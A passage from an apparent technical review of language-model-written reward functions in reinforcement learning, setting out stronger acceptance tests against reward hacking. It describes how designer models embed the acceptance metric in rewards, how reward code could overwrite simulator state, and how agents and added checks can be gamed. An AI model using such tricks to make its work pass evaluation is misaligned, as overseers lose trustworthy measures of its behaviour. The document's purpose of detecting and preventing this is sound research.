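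A designer model can also build the metric into its reward because it is prompted to. In RDA, Lee and colleagues give GPT-5 the code that defines success and ask for a large reward when the agent succeeds. In one reward for plugging in a charger, the success term is worth 8 points and the other terms total at most 6.8. Training then optimises the success condition directly. RDA chooses its rewards by GPT-5's ratings, but a loop that used the same prompt and accepted rewards by success rate would train its agents on its own acceptance metric.

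## Stronger acceptance tests

Passing an acceptance test is weaker evidence about a policy when the training reward already contains the acceptance metric, so a loop needs other evidence too. Some of that evidence is available before training, from the reward code and recordings of earlier policies. The rest comes from measuring or watching the new policy in more than one way.

### Restricting what reward code can do

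A reward function is a program, so it can do more than return a number. *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (Tandon, Mishra and colleagues) prints a reward function that a language model wrote for balancing a pole on a cart. The function belongs to the environment object and reads the pole's angle from it. This function is harmless, but one with the same access could overwrite the angle so that every metric reading it from that object would show an upright pole.

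Restricted execution removes this access. The loop runs the reward function in a separate process without files or a network connection, gives it a copy of the state, and accepts only numbers back. The loop computes the acceptance metric elsewhere, from the simulator's own records. A monitor can add some protection. For example, one of Shihab and colleagues' six detectors uses cryptographic checksums and a system-call trace to look for interference with the reward computation.

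Many loops only check that the code runs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) does this by calling each new reward on random states and actions. (This Ma worked at Sony AI and is not the Ma of Eureka.) Restricted execution is safer, but it still can't detect a reward that runs properly and teaches the wrong thing.

### Ranking recorded behaviour

CARD tests a reward on recorded behaviour before training a policy with it. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the method keeps recordings from earlier rounds and scores each one with the new reward. If the successes don't score above the failures, CARD doesn't train on that reward.

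The check takes very little computation. It would probably reject many rewards, because the unrefined rewards in Yang and colleagues' real-robot experiment did little better than chance at this ranking on two of three tasks.

This check can catch reward flooding, but only if the store contains an example. Suppose an earlier DoorKey policy walked in circles until time ran out. A reward that adds points for every forward step may give that recording a higher total than a quick success, in which case the check rejects the reward. If no earlier policy circled, the same reward passes. The check also can't run in the first round, or on a task where no policy has succeeded yet.

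Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to any ranking of behaviour that a person provides. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the person's ranking with the reward's, pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Full agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1.

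For example, suppose a reward gives 10 points to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked. These four options form six pairs. Most people would reverse the order of that pair but agree with the other five, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, using a version of the hungry and thirsty animal task. Participants received a ranking of 12 recorded runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They chose the reward that trained better agents in 65% of comparisons without the coefficient and 93% with it. Their reported workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. However, the ranking came from the task's own metric, which stood in for an expert. The study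 shows that the coefficient helps people match a reward to a known metric, but it didn't test whether people can easily supply a good ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgements instead. One researcher compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, in which a craft must land between two flags. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the reward's eight weights to match those preferences. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five who didn't (p = 0.042, one-sided). The second group's standard error was also 20 points, which implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have shrunk by nearly half.

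The Gran Turismo study used the coefficient in an automated loop. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the loop trained agents on only the five that best matched its stored preferences between earlier agents. Afterwards, the researchers pooled 400 preferences from all their searches and measured how often the better-aligned reward had also produced the preferred agent. This happened clearly more often than chance only when the coefficient was calculated from about 100 preferences or more. Each search had collected only 30 when it filtered its last batch, so the filter probably contributed little.

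### Eight checks for a reward or a metric

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight sanity checks, most of which a person can do without training anything. The paper treats a failure on any of the first four as a fault and a failure on any of the others as a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of acting instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
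| Preference order | The reward ranks two outcomes the opposite way from people |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse |
| Learnable loophole | Trained policies misbehave in a way the reward pays for |
| Missing attribute | No term covers an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until one agent did well |
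| Incomplete description | The published task leaves out details such as when an episode ends |

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars. Thirteen of them rewarded habits that are usually good but sometimes dangerous, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. Nine papers allowed a comparison between a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and in seven of those the crash received the higher total reward.

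The risk check finds the success rate p at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward. With the totals of 10, 0 and −50 from the earlier example, p is 5/6, so a policy that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in six still outranks a parked car. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they do. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

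In a reward-writing loop, these checks are more useful on the acceptance metric than on the training reward. Dense rewards nearly always include some guidance about how to act, and Singh and colleagues showed that agents can do better when trained on a reward that differs from the objective. The metric is supposed to measure the objective itself, so any departure from it is a fault. For the bus line, someone could check with arithmetic alone whether stranding more passengers can improve the score. But someone has to think of the right pair to compare.

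### Potential-based shaping

Another option is to restrict the form of the reward so that the designer model can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping for this purpose in 1999. It adds a difference between two states to a trusted base reward r:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and γ is the discount factor, which is below 1. Φ is the potential, a bounded function that scores how promising each state is.

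To see why this preserves the best policy, add up the extra terms over a run that never ends:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

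Muslimani and colleagues use this argument to prove that shaping preserves the whole ranking of behaviours, as long as the runs start from the same distribution of states. Their coefficient is therefore the same with and without shaping. If a run ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, so Φ should be zero in every final state.

This form prevents most flooding. For example, one DoorKey reward function rewarded the agent for every step it held the key. If holding the key instead had a potential of 0.2, the agent would gain about 0.2 for picking it up and lose about 0.2 for dropping it. Standing still with the key would earn zero, or slightly less because of the discount. In a loop, the designer model would write only the potential Φ, and fixed code would compute the difference.

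The guarantee preserves the best policy under r, so any fault in r remains. It also applies to the ideal result of training, and a poor potential can still slow learning. Since Φ depends only on the state, it can't directly penalise an action such as a long hold. The guarantee also rules out rewards that help an agent learn by ranking policies differently from the objective. On the bus line, the obvious base reward is total travel time, which trained a very poor policy on its own. A potential based on even gaps between buses might help without changing the goal, but it would need testing.

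### Limits on several measures

The simplest test to add after training is a separate limit on each outcome that matters. In Reward Copilot, the system by Tandon and colleagues, the user specifies a minimum, a maximum and a rank for every measure. For pole balancing, the pole must stay up for at least 85% of the longest possible episode, with an average tilt of at most 0.03 and an average cart displacement of at most 0.05. Each evaluation scores 1 if the policy breaks no limit and 0 otherwise, and the policy remains a candidate if its average score is above 0.70.

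The surviving policies then compete in pairs. A policy wins if it is at least a set percentage better on the top-ranked measure. If neither is, the two are compared on the next measure.

Tandon and colleagues report that the system roughly matched Eureka's scores and met the specifications more often. They call these results preliminary, and they tested only pole balancing and database tuning. The database specification had one limit, so only pole balancing tested several limits together.

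A threshold of 0.70 lets a policy break a limit in nearly three evaluations out of ten. That may be acceptable for a cart that wanders, but not for an arm that can crush someone. When a quantity can reach dangerous values, the test should limit its worst value at any single step.

The pairwise rule can also produce a cycle. Suppose three policies score 100, 104 and 108 on the first measure, the lower scorers do much better on the second, and the margin is 5%. The policy with 104 beats the one with 108 on the second measure, and the one with 100 beats the one with 104, also on the second measure. But the policy with 108 beats the one with 100 on the first measure, because the gap between them exceeds the margin. A loop that used this rule from one round to the next could still drift, losing about 4% at a time on its most important measure.

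The Gran Turismo study provides better evidence that limits catch real faults. The researchers described the task as winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. To grade the final agents, they set limits on time in contact with other cars and time off the track, and placed any agent that exceeded either limit last. They took the limits from the worst of five agents trained on the expert-designed reward for GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent.

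| Method (ten searches each) | Agents within both limits | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards a round, human feedback | 10 | 3 |
| One reward a round, human feedback | 8 | 1 |
| Ten rewards a round, feedback from a language model | 3 | 1 |

Seven of the ten searches without a person produced agents that broke a limit, and a test on finishing position alone could have accepted them. The grading may have been lenient. The researchers kept only the middle half of 100 races, ranked by performance, so an occasional terrible race would not have counted.

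### Withheld metrics and stress tests

The racing limits played no part in the search, so they also worked as a withheld metric. If the designer model never receives a metric's score, it can't revise the reward to suit that metric. The loop has to use a withheld metric sparingly, because even pass-or-fail results give away some information about it, as Dwork and colleagues' bound shows. The best time to use one is at the end of the search, on the reward someone intends to keep.

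Test conditions can be withheld too. A test on several unseen arrangements of food and water could have exposed many of the faulty rewards that Booth and colleagues' participants submitted. DrEureka, a later version of Eureka for real robots, varies the physics instead. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, DrEureka finds the range of each physical parameter over which a policy still succeeds, trains policies on varied physics within those ranges, and then compares them on the real robot. For the two-line bus system, fare-card records from a different morning would provide unseen test conditions.

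An evaluator stress test checks the metric instead of the policy. Someone writes a few deliberately bad policies and confirms that the metric scores them badly. The robots that hopped backwards and rocked in place were such a test, and HumanoidBench's walking and crawling rewards failed it. Shihab and colleagues did something similar for their detectors by building three environments to provoke reward hacking.

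Stress tests don't require training a policy, because people can write the bad policies by hand. For buses, these policies could include never holding, always holding for 90 seconds, and driving past crowded stops. The method misses any exploit that nobody thinks to write.

### Judging pairs of recordings

Some qualities, such as sportsmanship, are hard to score but fairly easy to compare. In the Gran Turismo loop, a vision-language model compared each pair of the five agents in a round, using video at ten frames per second and data on the cars' movements. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then turned the ten comparisons into a ranking.

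The researchers had ten people who knew the game judge a sample of the same pairs. The people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's agreement was 71% with the movement data alone and 63% with video alone. The people had only the video, so the model evidently extracted less information from the video than they did. A loop that uses such a judge should give it measurements from the simulator as well as pictures.

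A loop could use pairwise judgement as an acceptance test by comparing the candidate's policy with the best one so far. However, the verdict doesn't show how much better or worse the candidate's policy is, so a slight loss of quality and a severe one look the same. The judge's agreement rate with people also doesn't show how well it would notice a fault that people can't see on video, such as too much force.

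### Safety instructions and human review

During its reward search, DrEureka adds a request for stable, smooth motion to the designer model's prompt. This takes almost no effort and may prevent faults caused by the model leaving something out. But it changes only what the model writes, so the loop still needs a test of whether the policy moves smoothly. In the bus study, GPT-4 ignored an instruction by leaving a number for someone to tune. In Gran Turismo, every search started from the same request for good sportsmanship, yet most searches without human feedback broke the limits.

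Human review made a large difference there. With ten rewards a round, all ten searches with human feedback stayed within the limits, compared with three of the ten that used a language model's feedback. If the kind of feedback made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about 0.3% of the time. The review also took little work, since the reviewer commented on only one agent per round for four rounds. However, one of the researchers wrote all the comments, so another reviewer might have done better or worse.

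People can also notice when the evaluation itself is wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports finding inaccurate task descriptions while examining its results. An automatic judge that relied on those descriptions could not be expected to correct them. The paper warns against accepting a change merely because it satisfies an evaluator with flawed inputs or judgement.

Reviewers will learn more from the policy's worst test runs than from typical ones. They also need speeds and forces alongside the video, for the same reason a model does.

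### Can agents game the added checks too?

Every addition that scores behaviour is another measurement that optimisation can exploit. No list of metrics is complete, either. The Gran Turismo researchers added their limit on time off the track only after they saw some agents gain an advantage through illegal shortcuts.

This is a good reason to keep reviewing behaviour, but it doesn't justify relying on a single metric. If a policy must pass every check, adding another can only reduce the number of bad policies that get through. The reduction is greatest when gaming one measure lowers the score on another.

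Knox and colleagues give an example from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report how often the safety driver takes over or the system switches off. Drivers who rarely intervene make that figure look better, but they allow more collisions, which companies must also report. The two figures together are harder to distort than either one alone. On a bus line, the average time of finished trips and the share of unfinished trips work similarly, because stranding passengers can improve the average time but always increases the share of unfinished trips.

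A limit also creates less pressure than a score, because a policy already within the limit gains nothing by going further. The pressure grows if the loop reports every failure to the designer model, or if someone trains on the measure directly. Muslimani and colleagues' second paper turns their coefficient into an objective for learning reward functions. That may produce better rewards, but the coefficient is then no longer an independent check on the same preferences.

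A more practical objection is that extra checks reject good policies. If five independent checks each wrongly fail a good policy 5% of the time, at least one will reject it about 23% of the time. Shihab and colleagues' countermeasures cut hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but they found the trade-offs harder in practice, partly because of false alarms. A few checks for serious failures are therefore better than a long list of strict ones.

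### A combined test for the two-line bus system

Several of these additions fit into Yu and colleagues' loop without much change. Let the cost of a policy on one simulated morning be

C = (total time of finished trips + 4,000 × number of unfinished trips) / number of passengers

in seconds. Before the search, the operator fixes this penalty, a tolerance of 5%, a cap of 3% on unfinished trips and a limit of three attempts per iteration. The simple feedback rule serves as the first "best policy", so even the first reward has to pass a test. The loop then works as follows:

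1. Train a policy on the candidate reward.
2. Draw 30 new test seeds and run both the candidate's policy and the best policy so far on each of them.
3. Reject the candidate if more than 3% of its passengers don't finish their trips.
4. On each seed, subtract 1.05 times the best policy's cost from the candidate's cost. Accept the candidate only if the upper confidence bound on the average difference is zero or less.
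5. After a rejection, ask the refiner for a replacement. After three rejections, return to the last accepted reward and begin the next iteration from there.
6. At the end, return the policy with the best record, even if the loop accepted another one later. If no reward ever passed, keep the feedback rule.

The published averages are enough to apply the cap and a rough version of the tolerance test. Suppose the learned controller is the best policy so far, and a candidate reward produces a policy that never holds a bus.

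| Measure | Learned controller | No holding | Limit for the candidate | Does no holding pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished trips only, original 10% test | 1,443 s | 1,490 s | 1,587 s | Yes |
| Share of unfinished trips | 1.07% | 12.03% | 3% | No |
| Cost with unfinished trips, 5% test | 1,470 s | 1,792 s | 1,544 s | No |

The learned controller is within the cap, and the no-holding policy fails both new checks. Neither result depends much on the chosen numbers. Any cap from 1.1% to 12% would separate the two policies, and the no-holding policy fails the 5% test whenever an unfinished trip counts as more than about 1,730 seconds (29 minutes). The 5% tolerance is about 74 seconds here, less than a quarter of the learned controller's advantage over no holding.

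Applying step 4 in full would require both policies' results on each seed, because averages don't show how the difference between the policies varies across seeds. That hardly matters here, because the no-holding policy misses the limit by 248 seconds, while the learned controller's average travel time varied by only about 14 seconds from seed to seed. Paired results would matter for a candidate close to the limit.

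The test itself needs no extra training, but it needs more simulation. Each candidate in the single-line study trained for 70 episodes, and running two policies on 30 seeds adds 60 test episodes. Using ten seeds would add only 20, but would cause more wrong rejections.

A stricter test may also reject more candidates, and each replacement takes a full training run. The cold-start search on the single line used 14 runs. The new loop allows three attempts for the first reward and three for each of ten iterations, so it could use at most 33 runs. The original loop had no upper limit.

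Retraining with the chosen reward on three new seeds at the end would increase the number of training runs from 14 to 17, whereas training with every candidate reward on three seeds would take 42.
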